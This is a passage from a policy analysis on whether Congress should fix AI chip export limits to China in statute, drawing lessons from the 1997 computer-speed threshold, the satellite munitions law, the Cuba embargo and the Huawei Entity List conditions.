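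Past practice also favors Congress, since courts consider how the two branches have long divided their work. In 1998, Congress took satellite exports away from the Commerce Department after the executive had loosened the rules. The Arms Export Control Act bars weapons exports to state sponsors of terrorism unless the president notifies Congress and finds a sale essential to national security. Since the 1970s, it has also required notice to Congress before major weapons sales. Courts have never struck down that notice system, under which Congress can block a sale only by a joint resolution, which the president can veto.

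Unlike these arms laws, the AI OVERWATCH Act contains no waiver for the most advanced chips. Khawam defends the omission, arguing that "no plausible scenario requires emergency exports of advanced AI chips to China." Omitting the waiver makes the ban stricter but doesn't change who has the power to enact it. A ban on licenses only removes one thing the president could offer in talks with Beijing, so it is on firmer constitutional ground than a law that told the president what to say there.

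### Chips that change faster than laws

Critics of the bills stress how quickly the market moves. A columnist in Townhall (2026) argued, "Locking rigid rules into statute doesn't protect America — it freezes us in place," and noted that much more powerful chips come out every year.

A fixed threshold can become outdated because American chips improve well beyond it or because China becomes able to make comparable chips itself. Only the second removes the reason for the limit, since an H200 can be two generations behind the newest American chips and still be better than anything China makes in quantity.

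How soon Chinese chips catch up with a limit fixed in law depends on where Congress sets it. Feith testified in June 2026 that Nvidia's leading chips were five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best, that the gap could reach 17 times by 2027, and that Huawei's newest chip still lagged the H100, which dates from 2022. Chinese chips would therefore take some years to make a ban on anything better than the H200 pointless. A ban set just above the H20 might have been pointless from the start, if Bessent was right in July 2025 that Huawei already had an equivalent.

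Even after one Chinese chip matches the threshold, a limit still holds China back as long as its chip output is far below America's. Feith cites estimates by the Institute for Progress, another Washington think tank, which put American output in 2026 at the equivalent of 6.89 million B300s, Nvidia's improved Blackwell chip, and Huawei's at 62,000 to 160,000, or about 1 to 2 percent of the American total. But Huawei's volume is growing. It shipped 572,000 AI accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier, according to a later Townhall essay by Todd Tiahrt, a former Republican congressman. Tiahrt blames Biden-era controls for this growth, but it came while Washington was loosening them and Beijing was discouraging purchases from Nvidia.

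Khawam would deal with changing technology differently, by writing a procedure into law and leaving the outcome open. Commerce would notify Congress before licensing even the most advanced chips, and Congress could object. Khawam argues that the arms sales law has lasted 50 years partly because it works this way, whereas a ban can stay in force through inertia after the reasons for it have gone.

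The record of the arms sales law is discouraging for anyone who wants a firm limit. Members of Congress have introduced about 300 resolutions to disapprove sales under it, but none has blocked a sale, because the president can veto them. Informal objections by committee leaders often work better, but in February 2025 the administration went ahead with $8 billion in arms sales to Israel despite such an objection. Khawam concedes that the procedure depends on an executive that accepts oversight. The procedure also assumes that some chip sales to China would be safe to approve. If Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations is right that nobody can enforce conditions on these chips in China, the freedom to approve sales case by case is of little use.

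### A president's bargaining material

The bargaining argument has some force because in 2025 the United States needed rare earths, whose supply China controlled. Beijing had stopped exporting them entirely in response to Trump's tariffs, according to Fortune (2025). CSIS's *Trump Strikes a Deal to Restore Rare Earths Access* recounts that American manufacturers began shutting down operations for lack of them. China promised relief in Geneva in May, then delayed export licenses until the Americans resumed talks in London. If easing a chip control helped to reopen those factories, a president barred by law from easing it would have been in a worse position.

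Supporters of a statute think it would have improved the president's position in trade talks. "It's very helpful when Congress sets the floor of America's negotiating position," said Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute at the FDD Action briefing. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a negotiator who visibly cannot make a concession gives the other side little reason to press for it. By that logic, Beijing asks for chips because the president can grant them.

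This works only up to a point, because China could have gone on withholding rare earths until it got something else it wanted, and the administration had other things to give. It restricted exports of chip design software in May 2025 and lifted those restrictions in July. A law on AI chips would still leave the president tools like that, so it would narrow the president's choices without eliminating them.

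Fixing the limit in law would also remove the option of offering China Blackwells, which may be the chips with the most bargaining value. Chinese companies bought few H20s after the July reversal, and Beijing held back most of the H200s. Feith suggests that some officials there may have been holding out for Blackwells, which would also do the most for Chinese AI. Craig Singleton of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies warned at the same briefing that bargaining over controls could turn a long-term advantage into "a short-term diplomatic giveaway." China would keep any chips it received, but it could still tighten its rare earth licenses again at any time.

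### Mistakes that only Congress can correct

Tiahrt voted for the 1998 satellite law and now calls it a mistake that took nearly 15 years and another act of Congress to reform. William Reinsch raised a similar worry before the current bills, describing chip export policy in CSIS's *Properly Protecting U.S. Security* (2021) as a "carefully constructed balancing act" that amendments from Congress threatened to upset.

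To write a chip limit into law, Congress has to choose a formula, a number, a list of countries and a definition of each technical term. A mistake in any of these could ban harmless products or leave out dangerous ones. BIS can correct such a mistake by issuing a rule.

In practice, BIS has not always been quick. Officials took 18 months to act on the missing memory test in the October 2023 rule. An apparently worse gap followed in May 2025, when the administration stopped enforcing Biden's AI Diffusion Rule, a set of worldwide chip controls, without formally replacing it. Biden officials had moved the existing limits on sales to Chinese companies abroad into that rule. According to Feith, the lapse seems to have let Chinese subsidiaries in places such as Malaysia and Singapore buy servers full of Blackwell chips, until BIS announced on May 31, 2026 that such sales needed a license.

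Officials with full discretion left a serious mistake in place for about a year, but once they decided to act, they needed only a statement, issued on a Sunday. Congress would have had to pass a bill in both chambers and get the president's signature. The bills shorten that wait by letting Commerce change the thresholds after a set time, and the risk of a lasting error depends heavily on how well those provisions work.

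### Chips built to the line

Companies can already design chips to fit under a limit set by regulation, as Nvidia did with the H20, but a statute could make it harder for the government to respond. To restrict the H20, officials only had to tell Nvidia that it needed a license. If a statute sets a fixed limit and BIS cannot go beyond it, the next chip of this kind stays legal to export until Congress acts.

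Congress can avoid this by letting BIS tighten the statutory limit but not loosen it. Congress can also write the limit to cover later designs. The January 2026 version of the AI OVERWATCH Act would apply a lower threshold to chips first marketed after January 1, 2026 than to older ones like the H200.

Both solutions give up some of the predictability that supporters of a statute promise. If BIS can restrict a new chip at any time, a chipmaker knows what it cannot sell but can't be sure what it can. If Congress instead guaranteed that everything under the line would stay legal, engineers would know exactly what to design to stay within it. Congress has to decide whether it values that certainty more than BIS's ability to restrict new chips. A bill that aims to limit China's computing power has good reason to prefer the floor, which preserves that ability.

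### One chip under two rules

Suppose a chipmaker starts designing a chip for China in early April 2025 and needs two years to bring it to market. It keeps the chip below the published speed limit and gives it fast memory.

Within days the government restricts chips with fast memory. In July it agrees to allow them. By mid-January 2026 it has opened the market to the H200, so the new chip will have to compete with a much better one. The rule has changed three times in nine months. At that pace, it would change five more times in the 15 months left before launch. The company could not have known that the changes would slow after January.

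Uncertainty about whether a chip can be sold legally does not necessarily stop a company from designing it for China, though the uncertainty is expensive. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge on the H20. In an invented example, a design that costs $500 million and would earn $2.5 billion breaks even when the chance of a legal sale is one in five. The company can also lobby to improve its odds.

Now suppose a statute locks the limit for 30 months, as the SAFE Chips Act would, and the company starts its design on the day the law takes effect. It knows it cannot sell China a chip above the limit during the lock, so it spends nothing on designing one for that market unless it hopes to sell it afterward. The design takes 24 months, which leaves only six months of sales under rules the company knew at the start. An 18-month lock would expire six months before the chip launched. A short lock therefore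 makes clear which existing products a chipmaker cannot sell, but does little to help it plan new ones.

Under the changing rule, a Chinese cloud company should buy quickly whenever sales open, keep some orders with Huawei in case they close, and perhaps delay a large purchase in the hope that Washington will approve better chips. Under the 30-month lock, it has little reason to wait. It can buy domestic chips, rent computing power abroad where the rules allow, or turn to smugglers. Feith cites an estimate that smugglers had brought the equivalent of about 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's computing power, with a plausible range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The lock would deny the company the best chips it could otherwise buy legally and push more of its money toward Huawei and the black market.

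The Dutch government has to decide whether to restrict ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-printing machines, which expects about 20 percent of its 2026 revenue to come from China. While the US rule keeps changing, Dutch ministers could agree to give up those sales in spring and then see Washington approve Nvidia's in summer. Egan and Nie call this "a hard ask." If the law fixed the American limit for 30 months, ministers could tell ASML that American companies faced a lasting limit too. They would still want to know what happens after the 30 months, because customers that ASML loses to a Chinese supplier may not come back when the American limit ends.

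### When each case is strongest

The case for a statute is strongest when the banned chips are far better than anything China can make in quantity and the president already claims to oppose selling them. The limit will then become outdated slowly, and the president will lose few options that the administration admits to wanting. A ban on Blackwell-class chips met both conditions in late 2026, although the White House had not endorsed the bill, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

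The ban also has to last longer than a president might be tempted to trade it away. Senators cut its length from two years to 18 months in July 2026, according to an article posted by the Office of Senator Banks (2026). Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* described the version under negotiation in December as lasting at least 18 months. If that period began on January 1, 2027, the minimum would end in July 2028, more than six months before Trump leaves office.

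Leaving the limit to executive discretion makes more sense than fixing it in law when the limit is close to the performance of chips Chinese companies already make, or when officials are unsure which measure best reflects how useful a chip is. A limit near the H20's performance had both problems in 2025. Discretion is also more useful when China controls a supply that American factories cannot replace quickly, provided the president can regain that supply by trading something China could not keep using if the deal broke down.

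## The computer speed threshold Congress fixed in 1997 and how it aged

Congress has written a computing threshold into export law before. The National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 1998, which President Clinton signed in November 1997, put new conditions on exports of computers faster than 2,000 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS) to about 50 countries, including China and Russia. Chips for ordinary desktop computers passed that speed within two years. Presidents raised the threshold five times by March 2002, when it reached 190,000 MTOPS, and in 2006 officials replaced MTOPS with a different measure.

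### The measure and the law

The Commerce Department adopted MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second, in 1991 to decide which computers needed an export license. Like TPP today, it is a score that manufacturers calculate from a machine's design. An Intel 386, a personal computer chip from the 1980s, scores about 6. A computer with several processors scores a little less than the total of their individual scores. In 1999, one 733-megahertz Pentium III rated 1,710, and two together rated 3,177.

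Congress set the threshold after American computers turned up in foreign weapons laboratories. In 1996 the Clinton administration had begun letting companies sell computers of up to 7,000 MTOPS without a license to civilian buyers in "tier 3" countries, those that posed a risk of weapons proliferation or diversion. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) describes two cases that alarmed policymakers. Russia reportedly got 16 IBM computers for the site where Soviet scientists had designed their hydrogen bomb, and a Sun Microsystems machine reached a weapons institute run by the Chinese military. Clinton signed the act despite two earlier veto threats, according to the Arms Control Association's *Supercomputer Export Controls Strengthened* (1997).

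The procedure is still in the U.S. Code. A company that wants to ship a computer above the threshold to a tier 3 country must notify Commerce, which has 24 hours to pass the notice to the Departments of Defense, Energy and State and to the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. If Commerce or any of these agencies objects in writing within 10 days, the company needs a license. Otherwise, it can ship without one. The law therefore did not ban any exports, unlike the current AI chip bills. Diamond reported at the time, in *Congress Considers Tightening Export Controls for Supercomputers*, that an earlier version would have required the government's written approval before each sale.

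The president could raise the threshold without congressional approval by sending a report to four congressional committees and waiting 180 days. The report had to cover the extent to which other countries could supply computers between the old level and the new one, every militarily significant use of computers at the new level, and how those uses would affect US national security. In October 2000 Congress cut the wait to 60 days for later increases. McLoughlin and Fergusson give the original wait as 120 days, but that is the separate period for removing a country from the list of covered countries. The president could raise the threshold but could not remove China or Russia from the list, because the law keeps every nuclear-weapon state outside NATO on it.

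Commerce also had to check on every computer above 2,000 MTOPS after it arrived, and at first the president had no power to raise that figure. William Reinsch, who ran export controls at Commerce, objected that his staff would have to make these checks "in perpetuity," according to the Wisconsin Project's *New U.S. Controls on Supercomputers*. In October 1999, Congress tied the checks to the adjustable threshold instead.

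Commerce still fell behind on the checks. It completed 104 of the 390 it owed for fiscal year 1998, or 27 percent, all with favorable results, according to GAO's *1998 Legislative Mandate for High Performance Computers*. (GAO, now the Government Accountability Office, audits the executive branch for Congress.) By January 2002, more than 700 checks were overdue in China, where the government dictated the schedule, although some of those computers were by then too slow for export controls to cover.

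### How long each level lasted

As computers improved, more of them exceeded the fixed threshold. In April 1997 Reinsch told Congress that American companies were exporting about two affected machines a week. Between November 1997 and August 1999 the government approved exports of 4,092 computers above 2,000 MTOPS to tier 3 countries, nearly half of them to China, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (1999). That is about 44 a week. GAO's count includes processor upgrades and machines that needed a license anyway, so the two figures are not strictly comparable, but those differences probably don't account for a twentyfold increase.

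The table shows each level above which exporters had to give notice. The speeds for 1999 to 2001 are manufacturers' estimates, some of them forecasts, from GAO's 1999 report and its *Export Controls* (2000). The desktop speeds for 2004 come from McLoughlin and Fergusson. The last column compares the dates.

| Notice level (MTOPS) | Report to Congress | In force | Ordinary business computers (MTOPS) | How long the level stayed above them |
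|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | None (set by statute) | Nov. 1997 to Jan. 2000 | Desktop chips at 2,130 (AMD) and 2,469 (Motorola) by Oct. 1999 | 23 months at most |
| 6,500 | July 1999 | Jan. to Aug. 2000 | Four-processor servers at 6,250 by July 2000 | All 7 months, though eight-processor servers had already passed it |
| 12,500 | Feb. 2000 | Aug. 2000 to Feb. 2001 | Four-processor computers at about 24,000 in fall 2000 | About 4 months at most |
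| 28,000 | Aug. 2000 | Feb. 26, 2001 to March 2001 at the earliest | Eight-processor computers at 26,000 in early 2001 | Its whole term, possibly as little as 2 weeks |
| 85,000 | Jan. 2001 | About March 2001 to March 2002 | Same as above | About 12 months |
| 190,000 | Dec. 2001 | March 2002 to April 2006 | New desktops at 6,000 to 12,000 in 2004 | All 50 months |

The original threshold soon became outdated. By October 1999, a company had to notify the government to ship a single desktop computer with a new Motorola chip to a Chinese office. Clinton had reported an increase in July, but the 180-day wait kept the original threshold in force until January 2000. If Congress had barred changes for 30 months, as the SAFE Chips Act would for its chip limits, the threshold would have stayed in force for at least seven months after desktop chips passed it.

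The later increases went well beyond what faster chips required. The speed of the fastest mass-market chip less than doubled, from about 3,400 MTOPS at the end of 1999 to about 6,500 in early 2002, when Intel's Itanium was new. Over roughly the same period, the notice level rose 29-fold, from 6,500 to 190,000 MTOPS.

Most of the difference came from basing the limit on bigger machines. The 6,500 level roughly matched a computer with four Pentium processors. The 28,000 level was just above one with eight processors, and the 190,000 level matched a server with 32. Officials justified each increase by saying such computers were widely available, but GAO pointed out in 1999 that neither the law nor the regulations defined "widely available" or "uncontrollable." Without a definition, an administration could raise the limit by choosing a larger computer as its example.

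### What GAO found in the president's reports

GAO reviewed all six reports that presidents sent to Congress between 1999 and 2006 to justify new thresholds, and it faulted every one.

The evidence on supply was often weak. The 1999 report cited German and Japanese manufacturers, but both countries had export controls similar to America's. In December 2001 the Bush administration predicted that ten companies would soon be selling 32-processor Itanium servers. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) found that only one of them, Unisys, was making such a server by May 2002. Several others had no plans to, because they saw no software or market for it. Officials had relied on information from the computer industry, whose trade group had asked for the increase.

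The August 2000 report covered 22 military applications, while a government-commissioned study had listed 172 that ran on computers up to the new level. Defense officials told GAO they lacked the resources for an independent review. The reports never properly assessed how those uses would affect national security. Several argued instead that the American military depended on a strong American computer industry.

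The Defense Department replied in 2006 that a full list of military uses was impractical because there were so many and computing changed so quickly. This is plausible, since Pentagon data showed that computers at or below 190,000 MTOPS could meet 98 percent of its military computing needs, so almost any threshold would leave important uses below it. But GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold Does Not Fully* (2006) observed that the president's report did not tell Congress this, and that the agencies did not indicate they had sought a change in the law.

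GAO was mainly judging whether the reports met the law, and an increase can still be necessary when the report argues for it poorly. The first increase clearly was necessary, given the desktop chips of 1999. The increase to 190,000 MTOPS is harder to defend. In 2001 Commerce received only 16 license applications for computers at or above the old limit of 85,000 MTOPS and approved 15 of them, so that limit placed little burden on exporters. None of these criticisms stopped an increase, because the law required the president to send a report but made nobody responsible for rejecting a bad one.

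### Clusters and the trouble with MTOPS

A buyer could also get around a limit on single computers by connecting many slower ones. By May 1999 people had built clusters from ordinary parts that reached about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the limit Clinton announced in August 2000. Clustering added only 10 to 30 percent to the cost of the computers. Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, warned in an analysis that ignoring clusters "leads to a false sense of security." GAO concluded in 2000 that the controls were ineffective.

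Commerce quoted that conclusion back to GAO in 2002 to defend the increase to 190,000. GAO answered that clusters were slower and harder to run, and that a higher limit would let foreign buyers avoid them. Livermore estimated that clusters performed up to about a third as well as the best purpose-built parallel computers, and a Defense Department study in October 2001 found that they did not match the overall capabilities of American vendors' systems. Controls could therefore still slow a weapons program, even though they could not keep it from getting a lot of computing power.

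MTOPS was a poor measure even of single computers. It depended mostly on a processor's clock rate and left out how fast the machine could fetch data from memory or move it between processors. In 1995, two years before Congress put the measure into law, a study commissioned by Commerce and Defense found it a poor basis for export controls. In December 1997, a month after Clinton signed the act, officials, academics and industry representatives met to review it. They found that real performance could differ from the MTOPS score by a factor of two, and advised rechecking any such measure every two years.

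The statute made the measure harder to replace. Commerce told GAO in 2002 that the law required MTOPS and that only Congress could change this. The United States gave this as one of its reasons for opposing a European proposal to drop MTOPS from the controls of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinates controls on goods with military uses. Clinton recommended repeal in January 2001, but the House voted 217 to 207 against it in May 2003.

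### The replacement in 2006

The executive branch eventually changed the measure without a new law, and the statute still refers to MTOPS. The Wassenaar countries agreed on a new formula in December 2005, President Bush sent Congress a report in February 2006, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) put the formula into effect on April 24. BIS relied on the section of the 1997 act that let the president adjust the MTOPS level, although Commerce had said four years earlier that replacing MTOPS would take an act of Congress.

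The new measure, adjusted peak performance, counts only arithmetic on numbers of at least 64 bits, the precision scientific simulations need. It multiplies the speed of that arithmetic by 0.9 for vector processors, which perform one instruction on a whole row of numbers, and by 0.3 for all others. BIS set the limit at 0.75 weighted teraflops, or trillions of weighted operations per second. A vector computer reached the limit at about 0.83 trillion operations per second, and a machine built from ordinary processors reached it at 2.5 trillion. The weights let officials concentrate on specialized supercomputers and largely stop trying to control clusters of ordinary parts. According to GAO, 28 of the 29 computers that Commerce had licensed for countries of concern since the 2002 increase would no longer have needed a license.

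Presidents kept using the 1997 procedure after that. Visual Compliance's *Export Controls for High Performance Computers* reproduces a later BIS rule that cites a report sent to Congress in February 2011. In 2017, President Trump delegated the job of preparing such reports to the Commerce Secretary.

### How far the comparison with AI chips holds

The strongest parallel is that TPP, like MTOPS, measures arithmetic and ignores memory. In 2006 BIS rejected formulas that included memory or interconnect bandwidth because they were hard to define or required more of the manufacturers' private data. BIS defined both kinds of bandwidth for the January 2026 rule, so those problems are evidently manageable now.

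When BIS wrote the 2006 formula, it also dropped arithmetic on numbers shorter than 64 bits, since every cheap processor could do it and counting it inflated scores by as much as a factor of two. AI chips now do much of their work on 8-bit and 16-bit numbers. A chip with the H200's TPP but no 64-bit arithmetic would score zero on the 2006 measure. If Congress had written that formula into law, the law could have missed such chips no matter how low the limit was.

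The 1997 law covered assembled computers, while the AI rules cover chips as well as the machines that contain them. In 1999 American companies could send processors of up to 1,900 MTOPS to civilian buyers in China and Russia without a license. A buyer could combine several of these into a computer above the limit. Covering the chip itself prevents this, at least for chips above the threshold.

The markets differ even more. The processors that passed the 2,000 limit were Intel, AMD and Motorola chips for everyday computers, and resellers around the world stocked them. Nvidia and AMD sell data center chips mainly to companies that run large numbers of them, and TSMC makes nearly all of these chips. The H200 is unlikely to end up in ordinary office computers, so a limit near its performance should not become absurd the way the 1997 limit did. Data center chips are still hard to track, even though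 few companies make them. Smugglers have already taken many to China, and Commerce could not keep up with checks on a few hundred computers in 1998.

In some ways, AI chips look more like the supercomputers of the 1980s. McLoughlin and Fergusson recall that only a few supercomputers existed then, almost all of them American, and that controls were fairly simple. The United States and Japan, the two main producers, agreed in 1984 to coordinate their sales. But companies now sell AI chips by the million, and China has its own manufacturers.

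Chinese competition did little to weaken the 1997 limit. GAO's *Export Controls*, testimony from 1998, reported that tier 3 countries could not freely buy computers above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign suppliers, and that the machines Russia, China and India had built themselves were probably limited. The limit became outdated mainly because American companies sold so many fast processors. Huawei could make an AI chip limit outdated by catching up, even if American companies never sell China a chip above the limit.

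The 1990s problem could return with workstation and gaming cards. They are made for a much wider market, and the current rules exempt them below a TPP of 4,800. They get faster with each generation, so more of them will cross any fixed line. Congress will then have to restrict a common product or raise the limit, the same choice presidents faced in 1999. Chinese companies are already placing bulk orders for cards that remain legal, such as the RTX Pro 5500.

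## Satellites, Cuba, Huawei and oil: export bans Congress took into its own hands

The 1997 computer law let presidents raise its threshold, and they repeatedly did. Congress gave them less discretion in four other cases. It banned most crude oil exports in 1975, wrote the Cuban embargo into law in 1996, reclassified commercial satellites as munitions in 1998, and set conditions in 2019 for removing Huawei from a Commerce Department blacklist. The satellite and oil bans stayed in force after much of their justification was gone because only Congress could end them. The Cuba and Huawei restrictions also lasted, but presidents kept the power to license exceptions and used it heavily.

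### Why Congress reclassified satellites

In February 1996 a Chinese rocket crashed while carrying a satellite built by the American company Loral. A year earlier, another Chinese rocket had failed while carrying a satellite from Hughes, another American company. *The Myth of "ITAR-Free"* (Hoffner, 2020) recounts that an insurance broker would not cover more launches until the Chinese launch company explained the failure. The launch company set up a review committee that included engineers from Loral and Hughes but no US officials. The export license covered the satellite but not the rocket. Members of Congress feared that the engineers' advice had helped China's missile program, and the US government later fined both American companies heavily.

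In March 1996 President Clinton moved commercial satellites from the State Department's munitions list to the Commerce Control List. The incident came before that transfer, according to the Arms Control Association's *Congress Returns Export Control Over Satellites to State Department*, but critics still used it to attack the looser controls.

The House wanted to ban all satellite exports to China, but House and Senate negotiators settled on section 1513(a) of the defense act for fiscal year 1999, reproduced in *Public Law 105-261, Strom Thurmond NDAA for FY 1999, Sections 1511-1522*. It required that "all satellites and related items" on the Commerce list "shall be transferred to the United States Munitions List." The section had no performance threshold, expiry date or waiver, and it applied to exports to every country. Clinton signed the act on October 17, 1998, but objected that the transfer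 "could hamper the U.S. satellite industry." He asked Congress to fix the provision before it took effect on March 15, 1999, but Congress did not do so.

Khawam cites this law as a precedent for the mandatory denials in the AI OVERWATCH Act. The precedent is imperfect because section 1513 changed which department decided on licenses, and on what grounds, without requiring any denials. Commerce weighed trade interests as well as security and had 90 days to act, while State looked mainly at security and foreign policy and had no deadline. The transfer to State came closer to a ban for China, because the US arms embargo on China covers goods on the munitions list.

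### How much the law cost American manufacturers

American companies lost market share after the change, but estimates of the loss vary widely. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Defense Industrial Base Assessment* (2007), done with the Commerce Department, used several measures. The Foreign Service Journal (2025) and Breaking Defense, which cites CSIS, report a much steeper fall.

| Source | What it measures | Earlier US share | Later US share |
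|---|---|---|---|
| Air Force Research Laboratory | Satellite manufacturing revenue | 63% (1996–1998) | 42% (2002–2006) |
| Air Force Research Laboratory | Commercial communications satellites launched | 84% (1994–1998) | 65% (2002–2006) |
| Air Force Research Laboratory | The same, in geostationary orbit only | 72% (1994–1998) | 62% (2002–2006) |
| The Foreign Service Journal | Commercial satellite market | 73% (1995) | 25% (2005) |
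| Breaking Defense | "Space commerce" | About 70% | Under 30% (2008) |

The smallest drop, 10 percentage points, is for geostationary satellites, which stay above one spot on the equator. The laboratory considered these the best guide to a manufacturer's competitiveness because building them takes so much money and technology. American companies also made most of the small satellites launched in large groups in the late 1990s, which inflated the earlier totals.

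Companies told the laboratory that the munitions rules had cost them $2.35 billion in foreign sales from 2003 to 2006, or about $588 million a year. The government denied fewer than 1 percent of their applications, and the companies mainly blamed slow processing. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *U.S. Space Industry "Deep Dive" Assessment* (2014), a larger survey, put losses from export controls at $988 million to $2 billion from 2009 to 2012, or $247 million to $500 million a year. The industry's trade association estimated lost revenue at $21 billion from 1999 to 2009, according to Space War's *AIA Welcomes Export Control Review of Space Systems and Components* (2012). That is about $2 billion a year, more than three times what companies reported for 2003 to 2006.

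The timing suggests that the law caused only part of the decline. Manufacturers record revenue in the year a satellite is launched, typically 20 to 30 months after the contract, according to The Space Review. Most satellites launched from 1999 to 2001 therefore came from contracts signed before the law took effect. Yet the American share of revenue had already fallen 11 points in those years, to 52 percent, out of a total fall of 21 points by 2002–2006.

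Several other things hurt American manufacturers in the same period. The telecommunications slump bankrupted satellite operators such as Iridium and Globalstar. Via Satellite's *The ITAR Handicap* (2004), though otherwise critical of the rules, acknowledged that a strong dollar made European satellites cheaper by comparison. European governments were also building up their own space industries. Hoffner adds that the munitions rules had covered satellites for most of the time since 1976, including years when American companies dominated the market.

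The share also recovered before the law changed. William Reinsch, the former Commerce official, described it as "permanently lost" in Via Satellite's *Recovering from ITAR Possibly Tough for U.S. Satellite Industry* (2011). But by Hoffner's figures it was already returning to its earlier level in 2009, and it reached a record 69 percent in 2013, while satellites were still on the munitions list.

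The best-known evidence against the law is the "ITAR-free" satellite, named after the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, the State Department's munitions rules. In 2002 the French company Alcatel began marketing satellites without American parts, which customers could launch on cheap Chinese rockets. Alcatel's market share rose from about 10 percent in 1998 to over 20 percent in 2004. But the first ITAR-free satellite was not launched until April 2005, so the satellites could have contributed to that increase only if the figures count orders. The State Department later found that the most profitable model had always contained controlled American parts, for which suppliers had neglected to get licenses. By 2013 the manufacturer had dropped the line.

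The law seems to have hurt companies that make satellite parts more than those that make whole satellites, and market shares for whole satellites capture little of that harm. In the 2014 survey, 257 organizations said that export controls had encouraged foreign customers to avoid American products or design them out. One described itself as "the supplier of last choice" for customers in allied countries. The European Space Agency had a navigation sensor redesigned with French components instead of American ones. The law did damage the industry, but it probably explains less than half of the fall in the American share of satellite revenue.

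### Returning the decision, except for China

In October 2009 Congress ordered a review of the satellite controls. The resulting report, the Departments of Defense and State's *Risk Assessment of United States Space Export Control Policy* (2012), found that keeping ordinary communications satellites on the munitions list brought "limited national security benefits" and put American companies at a disadvantage. Satellites and their parts were the only goods with civilian uses that a statute required the government to treat as weapons. The president could move any other product off the munitions list once its use became mainly civilian.

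The departments also found that the law directed monitors to the wrong places. When an American satellite was launched from Russia, the manufacturer had to provide security for the table that had held the satellite, even after workers had attached the satellite to the rocket and the table was empty. But the law did not require anyone to monitor discussions between American and Russian engineers about adapting a Russian engine for a new American rocket, although those discussions carried a higher risk.

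Section 1261 of *H. R. 4310*, the defense act for fiscal year 2013, repealed the transfer. President Obama signed the act on January 2, 2013. New rules moved most commercial satellites back to Commerce in November 2014, five years after Congress asked for the review and more than 15 years after the original law took effect.

The same section bars exports of the released satellites and parts to China, North Korea and state sponsors of terrorism. The president can waive the bar case by case, after finding that a waiver is in the national interest and giving Congress 30 days' notice. Hoffner quotes Kevin Wolf, the Commerce official responsible for the reform, explaining that Congress made the reform legally conditional on keeping the China embargo. Congress had concluded that its mistake was restricting sales to allies.

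### Cuba: a codified embargo with the licenses left in

Presidents had maintained an embargo on Cuba since 1962, mostly through regulations they could change. Clinton resisted a bill to write the embargo into law until February 1996, when Cuban fighter jets shot down two small civilian planes, killing four people. He then signed the bill, the Helms-Burton Act, which took effect on March 12.

Section 102(h) of the act keeps in force the embargo "as in effect on March 1, 1996," including the Treasury Department's Cuba regulations. Under section 204, the president can suspend or end it only after determining that Cuba has a transitional or democratically elected government that meets the act's conditions.

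The Treasury regulations prohibited most dealings with Cuba "except as specifically authorized by the Secretary of the Treasury." When Congress made those regulations permanent, it preserved the power to authorize exceptions. Clinton used that power in 1999 to allow more travel and more money transfers to Cubans. Obama went much further in 2015 and 2016, when his administration issued general licenses for 12 categories of travel and Commerce moved some exports from a policy of denial to case-by-case review, as it would for the H200 a decade later. President Trump tightened the rules in 2017 and 2019, and President Biden loosened some of them in 2022. When Biden left office in January 2025, the embargo had been law for almost 29 years, but what it prohibited in practice had changed with each president.

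A chip bill could repeat this mistake by writing BIS's regulations into law as they stood after January 2026, which would preserve case-by-case review for the H200. The SAFE Chips Act avoids the problem by ordering Commerce to deny the licenses.

Congress barred licenses in two narrow provisions on Cuba. Section 1706(a) of the Cuban Democracy Act of 1992 provides that "no license may be issued" for trade with Cuba by foreign subsidiaries of American companies. It defines that trade by a Treasury regulation as it stood on July 1, 1989, so later changes to the regulation cannot shrink the ban. Canada and Britain responded by ordering companies on their territory not to comply. Section 910(b) of the Trade Sanctions Reform and Export Enhancement Act of 2000 bars federal officials from authorizing tourist travel to Cuba.

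Obama wanted Congress to end the embargo, but he left tourism illegal because he had no power to license it. He did loosen the rules for educational travel. From March 2016, Americans could arrange their own educational trips to meet Cuban people, and officials would have had trouble telling some of those trips from vacations. Officials who can no longer license an activity can still affect what the ban covers by interpreting its definitions.

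### Huawei: a locked list and an open license window

Congress restricted the president's options on Huawei because members feared that Trump would trade the controls away. In 2018 Trump had let the Chinese telecommunications company ZTE buy American parts again after Commerce cut it off. The Senate voted to restore the ban, but negotiators dropped that provision from the final defense bill. In May 2019 Commerce put Huawei on its Entity List, a blacklist of foreign companies that can receive American goods only under a license. Within days, Trump suggested that a trade deal with China might include Huawei.

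That July, a bipartisan group of senators proposed to keep Huawei on the list unless Congress passed a law removing it, and to let Congress block licenses for sales to the company. Congress enacted something weaker in section 1260I of the defense act for fiscal year 2020, which Trump signed on December 20, 2019. The Secretary of Commerce may not remove Huawei until the Secretary certifies to Congress that:

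- Huawei has sufficiently resolved the charges that led to its listing
- Huawei has sufficiently resolved any other charges of violating US sanctions
- regulations sufficiently restrict trade that would threaten American telecommunications systems
- Commerce has reduced other national security threats from Huawei as far as possible.

The conditions apply to removing Huawei from the list and do not stop Commerce from licensing sales to it. From November 2020 to April 2021, Commerce approved 113 licenses for Huawei's suppliers, worth about $61 billion, according to documents that House Republicans released in October 2021. That figure is the value of goods the suppliers were allowed to ship, and actual sales may have been much lower. The Biden administration later stopped approving most new licenses and in 2024 revoked some existing ones, though Section 1260I did not require it to do either.

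Through 2025 Commerce had not tried to remove Huawei, so the conditions were untested. They might do little to restrain an administration that wanted to remove the company, because the official who would remove it also certifies that the conditions are met, and words such as "sufficiently" leave room for judgment. The AI OVERWATCH Act has a similar weakness for chips such as the H200, which Commerce could license after certifications to Congress. Its flat ban on licenses for more advanced chips does not depend on a certification.

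### Crude oil: a ban that outlived the shortage

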